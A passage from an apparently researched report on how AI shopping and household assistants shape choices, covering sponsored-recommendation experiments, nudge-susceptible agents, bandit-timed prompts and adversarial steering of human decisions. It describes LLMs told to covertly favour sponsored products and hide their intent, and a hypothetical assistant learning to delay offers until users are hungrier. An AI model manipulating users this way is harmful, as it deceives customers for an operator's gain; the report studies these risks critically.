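Speech makes this worse. A web page usually gives some sign of its length, such as a scroll bar or a count of results, but two spoken suggestions can sound like a complete answer. Looking further also takes more effort, because the listener has to remember the suggestions, think of asking for more, and wait while the assistant reads out others it has also selected. None of the experiments described below tested omissions or speech directly, so it is unclear how much difference this makes.

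Chance variation also makes an operator's deliberate omissions harder to detect. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products that appeared in either answer appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for Google's AI summaries. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but a product's absence from a single answer is still very weak evidence that it was left out on purpose.

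Suppose an honest assistant picks five of 50 equally good products at random each time it is asked. Any given product is missing from 90% of its answers. A tester who suspects that the operator has excluded a product would have to ask 29 times, and find it missing every time, before the chance of an honest assistant producing that result fell below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). An ordinary customer asks only once, so they can't tell whether a missing product was excluded or left out by chance.

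Outside testers have practical problems too. PPC Land reports that Amazon offers no interface for other companies' software to query its shopping assistant, and that it blocks 47 AI bots from collecting data on its site. The developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are easier to test, but they are poor substitutes for the consumer versions. When asked identical questions moments apart, the developer and consumer versions of ChatGPT had only 12% of their cited websites in common.

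### Amazon's figure for Alexa+ on Fire TV

In August 2026, Amazon made Alexa+ available at no extra cost on all compatible Fire TV devices in the United States. Amazon said in its announcement that customers were picking "Alexa's top recommendation for search queries over 40% more" than they had with the original Alexa, a rare statistic on how people respond to an assistant's suggestions.

Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, interprets the increase as a narrowing of choice, with a spoken list of two or three titles replacing a grid that people could browse. Rijo also notes that the 40% is a relative change from a base that Amazon did not disclose. The share of searches that end with the top recommendation could have risen from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to 70%. Amazon also did not disclose the measurement period or method.

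It is also unclear whether the 40% refers to the share of searches that end in the top recommendation or to the total number of such picks. The phrase "for search queries" suggests a share. Amazon said that customers have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV as they had with the old assistant. If the 40% refers to total picks, and searches doubled along with conversations, the share would have fallen by about 30%.

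Amazon attributes the figure to improved recommendations, which is quite plausible. A viewer can now ask for a top-rated thriller and then add that it should be newer or have a female lead, so the first suggestion ought to suit them more often. But the figure would also rise if the assistant had become more persuasive. To separate the two effects, Amazon could shuffle the top few suggestions for a random group of viewers. If these viewers still tended to pick whatever came first, position would explain much of the figure.

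Similarly, Amazon reports that customers who explore items with Alexa+ make three times more purchases on their devices than with the classic Alexa. Here too, the baseline is undisclosed, and people who took to the new assistant may already have been keener shoppers.

### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Controlled experiments can isolate an assistant's influence on choices in a way company statistics can't, because the researchers decide at random what the assistant promotes. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with 528 people in the United Kingdom. Participants spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then said which they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one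 novel by playing up its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying.

In one conversation, a participant said they liked fantasy and crime fiction. The assistant acknowledged that this pointed to *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish fall from the sky. But it had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, so it suggested that reading outside one's usual genres is exciting. When the participant agreed, it praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood*.

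Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. When asked, 39% did not recognise that the assistant had tried to influence them. Ordinary shoppers might well notice less, since these participants had read beforehand that the assistant worked for a seller with a preference, and they could earn £2 for answering correctly. The steering also worked on people who noticed it. But the purchase was hypothetical and the books were similar in author, price and rating, so participants had little to lose by switching.

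Later work found even lower awareness. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues (2025), in which users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. In it, 2,012 American ebook readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. A random fifth of the books on display were "sponsored", so these were on average as good as the rest and would make up 20% of choices by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others talked to one of five AI models, which retrieved five books at a time and displayed them in a row that people could swipe through.

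| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 1.5 |
| Chat, AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | 6.3 |
| Chat, AI told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 |
| Chat, AI told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | 2.7 |

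The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The last column uses the shortlist model to calculate the weight a sponsored book would need to produce the observed share of choices if each of four other books had a weight of 1.

Order mattered less here than in the worked example. First place in the chat had a weight of about 1.5, and Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of first place on the search page from chance. Order may matter more in speech, where people cannot glance along a row of covers. What the AI wrote about the books mattered far more than their position. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

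The warning and the "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was told to hide its intent, it had less influence but still moved many more people than order alone did. Only 14.6% of participants in that group reported any bias.

When told simply to persuade, the AI models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also attached caveats to the alternatives or dismissed them in a flat sentence, and these two habits were better predictors of a sponsored choice than any form of praise. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Salvi and colleagues compare the pattern to "selective neglect". The comparison is reasonable, since an alternative that gets one dull sentence is only nominally on the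 shortlist.

It is less clear that the participants were worse off. Each could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When participants in the persuasion groups learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five points, so most people did not change their decision. One would expect this if the sponsored books were as good as the others, as in the version of the shortlist where the customer loses nothing.

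Real sponsors may charge more than their competitors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which 23 leading models had instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

### Comparison tables and decoys

Customers can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats the flight experiment on twelve models and adds four short prompts that a user could type, including a request for a table. The most effective prompt reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But customers have to think of asking, and a table is awkward to read aloud.

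A table also includes only the options that got through retrieval and filtering, and the operator can choose those to make one of them look good. Suppose the household assistant earns most from a $14 curry that arrives in 30 minutes, and the family is also considering a $10 pizza that takes 50. The assistant adds a $16 curry that takes 40 minutes. This option, called a decoy, is more expensive and slower than the first curry, so it makes the first curry look like a bargain. It doesn't do the same for the pizza, because it would arrive sooner than the pizza. A customer who checked the table would find every entry accurate.

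### When sellers influence the assistant

In the cases discussed so far, the assistant influences a person who makes the final choice. If the assistant chooses for the person, sellers can try to influence it through the same defaults, labels and layouts they use on people.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight models on a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden in a table, and the player loses points for each cell they reveal, so a good player reveals a few cells and then decides. In half of the games, the player could accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total.

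Without the default, people earned about 161 points on average. A perfect player would have earned 184, and a player choosing at random would have earned 150. GPT-4o did about as well as people, earning 163, but the smaller GPT-4o Mini spent so many points on looking that it earned only 143, less than random choice. With the default, people's average rose to 175 points, and the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two other models all rose to exactly 179.54. The identical scores strongly suggest that all four models accepted the default every time.

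In this game the default was usually a good basket, so accepting it was a good strategy, but a shop can make any product the default. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them examples of human play removed their sensitivity to nudges.

These models are old, but newer ones can also be influenced. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,600 shopping agents based on six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Some agents saw a default, some saw a social influence nudge, and the rest saw neither. Both kinds of nudge changed what the agents chose.

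Halimeh and colleagues also compared agents that reasoned at length with agents that did not reason at all. More reasoning made the agents less susceptible to defaults, mainly in the larger models, but more susceptible to social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. An operator who increased an agent's reasoning to protect customers from a shop's defaults could therefore leave them more exposed to its use of social influence. Halimeh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bösch that found decoys work on such agents.

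Sellers may already be adapting. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They wanted to know how much the text of a listing reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. Their measure is the reduction in a model's uncertainty about that decision once it has the listing:

information = H(decision) − H(decision given the listing),

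where H is uncertainty in bits. A listing that made the decision no easier to predict would score zero.

After the release of ChatGPT, this measure rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest rise possible. A separate study with people found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them. The two results could differ because of phrases such as "high customer satisfaction", which add nothing for a person looking at the reviews but might influence an agent. The measure rises whenever an agent's decision becomes more predictable, including when the agent becomes more certain to reject a product, so it doesn't show that listings have become better at persuading AI agents. Listings with higher scores did have more reviews, a rough stand-in for sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

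Sellers on Amazon can influence its shopping assistant through product database fields that shoppers never see. According to a Workflow Labs analysis reported by PPC Land, the assistant relies heavily on these fields, which include material and intended use, and most brands leave about half of them empty. Filling them in accurately helps customers find what they want. But a seller who exaggerates in them might get a windbreaker recommended for hiking, and a customer reading the product page would not see the claim.

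Since November 2025, Amazon's shopping assistant has also been able to buy a product by itself when the price falls to a target the customer has set. The customer then has 24 hours to cancel. Sellers have little room to influence the assistant in these purchases, because the customer has already named the product and the price. They would have much more if the customer just told the assistant to get more washing powder, and the right to cancel would then help only customers who checked the order.

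## Choosing the moment: how a system learns when to ask

The household assistant brought up dinner at half past five, when the first person home was hungry. At three o'clock that person might still have meant to cook, and by nine they would have eaten. An operator that earns a commission on deliveries would like to know when people are most likely to say yes, and its software can learn this by trying different times and recording the answers. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from health apps that encourage people to walk more, eat less salt or stop smoking.

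### How a health app picks its moments

Researchers call such an app a just-in-time adaptive intervention. Its designers have to specify when it can act, what information it uses and how it decides. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of a programme for people who are trying to quit smoking. The programme selects an action every two hours while the person is awake, and each of these times is called a decision point. The selection depends on a context variable (called a "tailoring variable" in the field), here the person's self-reported stress. A decision rule is an if-then statement that links the context to an action, such as suggesting a short exercise when stress is high and sending nothing otherwise.

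The programme's goal is a week without cigarettes by week 12. That gives one result per person after up to three months, which is far too slow for learning whether to prompt at ten o'clock or noon. Designers therefore also use a short-term outcome, such as whether the person used a coping technique within an hour of the prompt. Shops hardly have this problem, because their goal is a sale, which can follow a prompt within a minute.

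### Randomising every prompt

In an ordinary trial, researchers randomise each person once, either to the app or to a control group. In a micro-randomised trial, they randomise each person again at every decision point, so that chance determines whether a prompt goes out. In its simplest form, the effect of a prompt is then

effect = average outcome after a prompt − average outcome after no prompt.

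Each participant contributes to both averages many times, so even a small group can give a useful answer. Researchers can also calculate the effect separately for mornings and evenings, or for the first week and the last, to see when prompts work.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports a six-week trial of this kind with 44 adults and HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Participants chose up to five times of day, and at each one the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to sit less, or nothing. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the data, the app also sent nothing if its sensors showed the person was already walking.

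People took 14% more steps in the half hour after a suggestion than they did without one, an increase of 35 over an average of 253 (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the count. That effect fell steeply over the following weeks, so a three-day test would have made the app look far more effective than it was.

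A larger trial found no clear effect on walking. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) followed 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months and randomised them at 187,517 decision points. The messages took account of the weather, the time of day and how easily the person could move about. Messages about activity increased steps in the next hour by an estimated 1% (95% confidence interval from a 2% decrease to a 4% increase). Messages about food did not increase the number of low-salt choices people recorded.

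The food messages did nearly double people's use of the app over the next hour. A doctor would consider this a poor substitute for eating less salt, but it could help an operator that sells things inside its app, because getting people to open the app may be the hardest part of making a sale.

### Thompson sampling

HeartSteps randomised its prompts to learn about them. A commercial operator would want to start using what it has learned before the experiment is over. Bandit algorithms learn and apply what they have learned at the same time. They are named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler with several machines has to decide how long to test them all before settling on the one that seems to pay best. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes Thompson sampling as the most common choice in trials of digital health programmes.

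Suppose the household assistant can ask about dinner at half past five or at seven, and the operator wants to know which time gets more orders. Thompson sampling repeats four steps each day:

1. For each time, the system keeps a probability distribution over the possible acceptance rates, based on the answers so far.
2. It draws one random number from each distribution.
3. It asks at the time whose number is higher.
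4. It records the answer and updates the distribution for that time.

Before the first evening, the system might treat every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s acceptances and f refusals at a given time of day, the distribution for that time is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). If the family has accepted on four of five evenings at half past five and on two of five at seven, the means are 5/7 (about 71%) and 3/7 (about 43%).

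The distributions are still wide after so few evenings, so the number drawn for seven o'clock will be the higher one about 12% of the time, and on those evenings the system will ask at seven. This keeps testing whether the early results were a fluke. With ten times as many evenings and the same proportions, the system would almost never ask at seven. The testing fades out as evidence accumulates, so nobody has to decide when to stop it.

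As *Practical considerations* explains, the remaining randomness lets researchers estimate afterwards whether and when the prompts worked, which is harder with an algorithm that follows a fixed rule. An operator can do the same, in effect running a permanent experiment on its customers as part of the ordinary service.

A system can also keep separate estimates for different contexts, such as cold evenings or days when the children are home, which are part of the x in the earlier description of an autonomous choice architect. But a family has only one dinner a day, so dividing the dinners among many contexts leaves little evidence about each. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes an algorithm, designed for the second version of the app, that learns about each person separately. The paper suggests that pooling data across similar participants would speed up learning, especially for people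 who join late.

The new algorithm also deals with a weakness of the simple method, which counts only the immediate response. A prompt that gets a yes today may make the person more likely to ignore tomorrow's, as the decline in HeartSteps suggests. The algorithm therefore keeps a running measure of recent prompting, called a dosage, and uses it to account for the effect of a prompt on later ones. In simulations based on data from the first version of HeartSteps, it did better than a Thompson sampling bandit. A seller using the same idea would pester people less, in order to save their attention for the moments when they were most likely to buy.

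### A learning algorithm for 13,000 Fitbit users

In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive prompts by randomly assigning 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to one of four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra prompts. The other three got one a day, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., on one of six themes such as planning or the benefits of exercise. The software chose the theme and time at random for one of these groups, by a fixed rule based on an initial survey for another, and with a learning algorithm for the third.

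The algorithm was simpler than Thompson sampling. On some days it sent the combination of theme and time that its model predicted would work best, and on the others it picked a combination at random. Lee and colleagues describe the proportions inconsistently, but probably mean that the algorithm followed the model on 70 to 80% of days. They retrained the model every week on data from everyone in the group, so what each person received depended partly on how strangers had responded, as in Yeung's account of the hypernudge.

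| Learning group compared with | Extra steps per day, month 1 | Extra steps per day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Prompts by fixed rule | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

Participants averaged about 5,600 steps a day beforehand, so the algorithm's first-month advantage over random prompts was about 4%. Lee and colleagues had chosen in advance the second-month comparisons with the random and fixed groups as their main tests, and the algorithm did not clearly do better in them. The analysis covers only the 7,711 people who qualified and had enough data, 86% of whom were women.

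The fixed rule did no better than chance, even though it favoured the time of day each person said they preferred and themes that matched what they said was stopping them from exercising. People may not know which prompts will work on them, or what works may change from day to day. The algorithm seems to have learned more about differences between people than about timing. A person's usual step count, weight and age influenced its choices most, and none of these changes between morning and afternoon. With only two times of day available, it had little to learn about timing.

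### What timing alone can do

The Fitbit algorithm chose the message and the time together, so the trial can't show what timing contributed. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports an early laboratory experiment that isolated the effect of timing. People chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and after each choice a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward.

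A program called the adversary assigned the rewards, aiming to make people choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 turns, so it could control only when each square gave a reward. It also had to fix each turn's assignment before the person chose.

Training the adversary on real people would have taken far too many games, so Dezfouli and colleagues first built a simulated person, which they call the learner model. This was a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. They trained it to predict a player's next choice, using records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against the learner model, giving the adversary a point every time the simulated person chose the target. When real people played, the learner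 model tracked their choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which set the rewards for the next turn.

The adversary put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If there is a 90% chance that someone will choose the target, a reward on the other square has a 90% chance of going unseen, but it still counts towards the required 25. In simulations, the adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had settled there, the adversary spaced those rewards out to save some for later, and used up the other square's rewards unnoticed. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they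 had left it.

The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target on 70% of turns, compared with 76% for the simulated players and the 50% expected from equally rewarding squares. The method depends on an accurate model of the person. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, instead of the human data, got simulated humans to choose the target only 58% of the time.

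Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In one, which lasted 350 turns, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random sequence. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert to them.

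The other task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its goal was to equalise the two players' earnings, the gap shrank. This task involved amounts as well as timing, but it shows how the same method can exploit people or treat them fairly depending on the goal.

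### The choice engineering competition

The game with the two squares came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition was meant to test whether steering people with mathematical models of choice, which the paper calls "choice engineering", works better than using psychological rules of thumb. Research teams could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each choice. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test them all.

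The organisers had already simulated what a good model might achieve. Their artificial player used Q-learning, a standard method that updates the estimated value of each option after every result. A rule of thumb, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last, led this player to choose the target 55% of the time. An adaptive schedule designed for Q-learning raised that to 70%, but one designed for a different model produced only 52%.

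The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several habits, including repeating the last choice and following recent trends. It beat the schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

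Yet the entry that produced the largest bias was based on intuition. Its designers had noticed that colleagues who tried their early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the resulting program, RaCaS, which gave the target a pattern people could discover. The target gave a reward on every second choice at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only when they had committed to the target again. People chose the target 69.8% of the time.

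CATIE probably won among the fixed schedules and RaCaS among the adaptive programs, which would explain why both are said to have won the competition. Even among the fixed schedules, intuition did almost as well as the winner. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, reports that the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. The competition therefore gives little evidence that models beat good intuition. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained also reached 70% in this game, though with different participants, without anyone having to devise its tactics beforehand.

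The best fixed schedule moved people about 15 percentage points from an even split without using any information about their choices. RaCaS, which adapted to each person, added only about five more points.

The steering also cost people money. Participants who faced RaCaS earned about 25 of the 50 rewards, roughly what they would have earned by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. The loss was trivial at a cent per reward, but the steering worked against people's goal of earning as much as they could.

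### From two squares to a kitchen

These games differ greatly from choices made at home. Someone who dislikes curry will turn it down at any hour, but players have no such preferences among squares. The participants made 100 choices in one sitting. A family choosing one dinner a day would take more than three months to make as many, and its tastes and routines would change in that time. The family could also look at other menus, while the players had only the faces on the screen to guide them.

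The adversary also controlled the rewards, which gave it more power than a system that only chooses when to ask a question. The nearest equivalent in a home would be a discount or free delivery that arrives just as the family is settling into a habit. Harrah's casinos came closer by timing offers to reach players who were losing.

The health trials took place in ordinary life, and their effects were much smaller. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also cite an analysis of published nudge experiments which found that the average effect was close to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results. That average combines very different techniques, and defaults clearly do better than the average. Timing might also work better for a seller than for a doctor, since saying yes to a curry takes less effort than going for a walk. None of these experiments measured that, so the 70%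 figure is best treated as evidence that timing can influence choices, not as a forecast of its effect at home.

### Hunger, fatigue and time pressure

The best-known evidence that a person's condition affects their decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges whose days were divided into three sessions by food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour was about 65% at the start of each session and fell almost to zero by the end. One interpretation was that tired or hungry judges fell back on the easier decision of leaving the prisoner where they were.

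Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016) then noted that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will produce some of the same decline without being tired or hungry. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect. A fall from 65% to almost nothing is also implausibly large for an effect of hunger. Hunger or tiredness may have affected the judges somewhat, but these data can't show by how much.

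Evidence on mental fatigue is mixed too. An influential theory held that self-control draws on a limited supply that earlier effort uses up, but when 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants, they found an effect close to zero. However, *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) found that American doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as a morning or afternoon clinic went on. Either fatigue or running late could explain this. The 2016 experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they are weak evidence about someone who has just finished a ten-hour shift.

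Hunger has a more specific effect, at least on choices about food. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose while hungry were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, although their current hunger had no bearing on how they would feel the following week. In the household example, the assistant similarly asks about dinner at the hour when a hot delivery sounds best.

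In experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), people under time pressure worked faster, looked at less of the information about each option, and were more selective about what they looked at. If the assistant says that an offer ends in five minutes, the customer will probably compare fewer meals, and whatever the assistant has chosen to mention will matter more.

### Detecting a state and producing one

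Designers of health apps look for particular states in their users. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* distinguishes states of vulnerability, when a person is at risk of harm, from states of receptivity, when the person is able and willing to accept support. A program that detects an urge to gamble could send a message from a counsellor, but a betting company could use the same program to send a free bet.

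In both cases the system detects a state that would have arisen anyway. A system that controls a home could also produce one. Suppose the assistant could ask about dinner at five, when the first person comes in, but waits until half past because hungrier people order more. The person would have been hungry at half past five anyway, but asking at five would have let them decide before they were that hungry. The assistant could go further by leaving out its usual reminder to take something out of the freezer, or by asking tedious questions about the boiler during the half hour. It would then be helping to create the hunger, fatigue or lack of alternatives that the operator profits from.

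Nobody would have to intend this. If the operator's goal is commission and "wait 30 minutes" is an available action, Thompson sampling will tend to choose the delay if it leads to more orders. The algorithm has no representation of hunger and only records that people accept more often when asked at half past five.

A simple bandit is unlikely to plan a longer sequence because it treats each decision separately. The adversary in the investment game, by contrast, was rewarded for its total over all ten rounds, so it learned to take losses in the early rounds to build trust it could exploit later. An assistant trained on revenue over a whole evening or year could learn similar sequences, and might even learn to change what people want as well as when they want it.

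An outside observer would find it hard to tell the two apart, since a record of questions at half past five fits both. An auditor could use micro-randomisation to find out what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The assistant would ask at the first opportunity on some evenings and wait on others, chosen at random. The auditor would then ask people how hungry or tired they were when the question came. If people were hungrier on the evenings when the assistant waited, the delay caused the difference. This test would require the operator's cooperation, or a law that compelled it.

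### Language models that select the nudge

A bandit can choose only from the actions its designers have listed, and it has no information about people until it has tried those actions. Language models can relax both limits. The Fitbit trial made only small use of one. Behavioural scientists wrote about 20 messages for each theme and added five to ten that a language model had written and experts had checked. The bandit chose the theme, and the software picked a message on that theme at random.

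Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, give the language model most of the work. Their prototype is a web dashboard for managing household appliances. It records how long people hesitate, what they click and how much energy they use, and it reads their facial expressions through a camera. A language model uses such data to classify the person in three ways:

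- whether they are thinking intuitively or analytically;
- how ready they are to change their habits;
- how much attention they have to spare.

The model then chooses one of 23 nudging techniques and writes the message. It also adjusts the text size, colours and chart type to suit the person.

Fifteen people tried the prototype for 20 to 30 minutes each. In eight of the 15 sessions, the model chose a just-in-time prompt, in which the timing is part of the technique. Participants rated the messages 4.73 out of 5 on average for being helpful and appropriate. Santilli and colleagues also report that people looked happier afterwards, but the software's happiness score rose only from 0.00017 to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it detected practically no happiness before or after. The evaluation had no control group and did not measure whether anyone saved energy. It shows that such a system can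 run from start to finish, but not whether the model's choice of technique was any better than a random one.

The model also labelled 11 of the 15 people as intuitive thinkers, and nobody checked this against a psychological test. One of the software architects who reviewed the design worried that an update to the language model could change how it classifies people, and therefore how the whole system behaves. A bandit can correct its estimates because it learns from what people actually did. A language model may make a better first guess about a stranger, but it can keep making the same mistake unless someone feeds the results back to it.

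An operator could have a language model propose messages and moments while a bandit learns which ones work. The experts reviewed all the Fitbit messages in advance, but nobody could do that here because the list of actions would have no fixed end.

Santilli and colleagues tried to build in safeguards by planning a separate module that checks every message for compliance with European law before the user sees it. One reviewer praised this separation because it makes the check possible to test and audit. In the prototype, however, the module adds instructions to the language model's prompts to avoid manipulative techniques. The same model is therefore used both to find an effective nudge and to judge whether it is acceptable.

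## Light, sound, temperature and what lies within reach

The research on timing used health apps and laboratory games, all of which reached people through a screen. Staging changes the rest of the room, and psychologists and marketers were experimenting with it decades before software could control a room. Their evidence is fairly good on where food is placed, and much weaker on music and light.

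### Reach and availability

People tend to eat more of what is close to them. Effort probably explains part of this, as it does with thermostats, since fetching a biscuit from the kitchen is more work than taking one from the desk. A nearby biscuit is also in view, so people think of it more often. Availability is the number of options of a given kind. Even if everything is equally close, a canteen with six kinds of crisps and one kind of fruit will presumably sell more crisps than a canteen with one kind of crisps and six kinds of fruit.

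Hollands, Carter and colleagues (2019) pooled the randomised trials on availability and proximity for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health evidence, in *Altering the availability or proximity of food, alcohol, and tobacco products*. Their search, which ran to July 2018, found 24 studies on food and none on alcohol or tobacco.

| Change | Outcome | People | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Certainty | Change to a 200-calorie snack |
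|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options | Amount chosen | 154 | −1.13 (−1.90 to −0.37) | Low | −71 |
| Fewer options | Amount eaten | 150 | −0.55 (−1.27 to 0.18) | Low | −35 |
| Food farther away | Amount chosen | 41 | −0.65 (−1.29 to −0.01) | Very low | −41 |
| Food farther away | Amount eaten | 1,098 | −0.60 (−0.84 to −0.36) | Low | −38 |

Hollands and colleagues calculated the first two calorie figures. The other two use the same conversion, in which one standard deviation is 63 calories.

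These effects are large for nudges. Moving food farther away reduced eating by nearly as many standard deviations as making an option the default raised its uptake in the studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled. But "low" certainty in Cochrane's rating system means the true effect is quite likely to differ substantially from the estimate. There were concerns about bias in 20 of the 24 studies, and 14 of the 24 took place in laboratories. Distance also had a larger effect in the studies most at risk of bias, and in those where no other food was around. Real kitchens and shops contain other food, so the effects there are probably smaller.

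Other reviews add little. *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions*, an overview of reviews, covers ten on the positioning of food and rates confidence in nine of them as low or critically low. The tenth appears to be the Cochrane review.

*Impact of supermarket fruit and vegetable placement on store sales, customer purchasing* reports a trial outside the laboratory, in 36 English discount supermarkets. For six months, 18 of the stores had an enlarged fruit and vegetable section near the entrance, and researchers followed the purchases of 580 women with loyalty cards. Before the change, the share of households buying fresh produce was almost the same in these stores as in the 18 comparison stores. It was 0.6 percentage points higher in the stores with the new layout after three months, and 3.3 points higher after six. The six-month estimate is compatible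 with anything from a drop of 2.5 points to a rise of about 9.

The comparison was also weaker by then. *Implementation of a UK supermarket intervention to increase purchasing of fresh fruit* reports that 39% of the comparison stores had produce at the front of the first aisle at six months, up from 23% at one month. The new layout may have had a modest effect on what households bought, but the trial did not establish one.

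Since October 2022, England has tried the reverse, restricting by law where shops can display food high in fat, sugar or salt. The University of Leeds' *Positive impact of supermarket junk food restrictions revealed* describes an evaluation that used sales data from Asda, Morrisons, Sainsbury's and Tesco. Products covered by the rules fell from 20 to 19 of every 100 items sold. The campaign group Sustain (2025) puts the fall at about two million items a day. Food prices were rising fast at the time, so the rules may not account for all of it.

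STV News' *Supermarket junk food restrictions led to significant cut in purchases* reports that 73% of the nearly 2,000 shoppers in the evaluation's survey did not expect the rules to change their own shopping. Most of them may have been right, because a 5% fall removes only one such item in 20 from the country's shopping and can leave most trolleys unchanged. That fall is far below the laboratory estimates, but it matters a great deal to anyone who controls the shelves of four supermarket chains.

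### Music in shops

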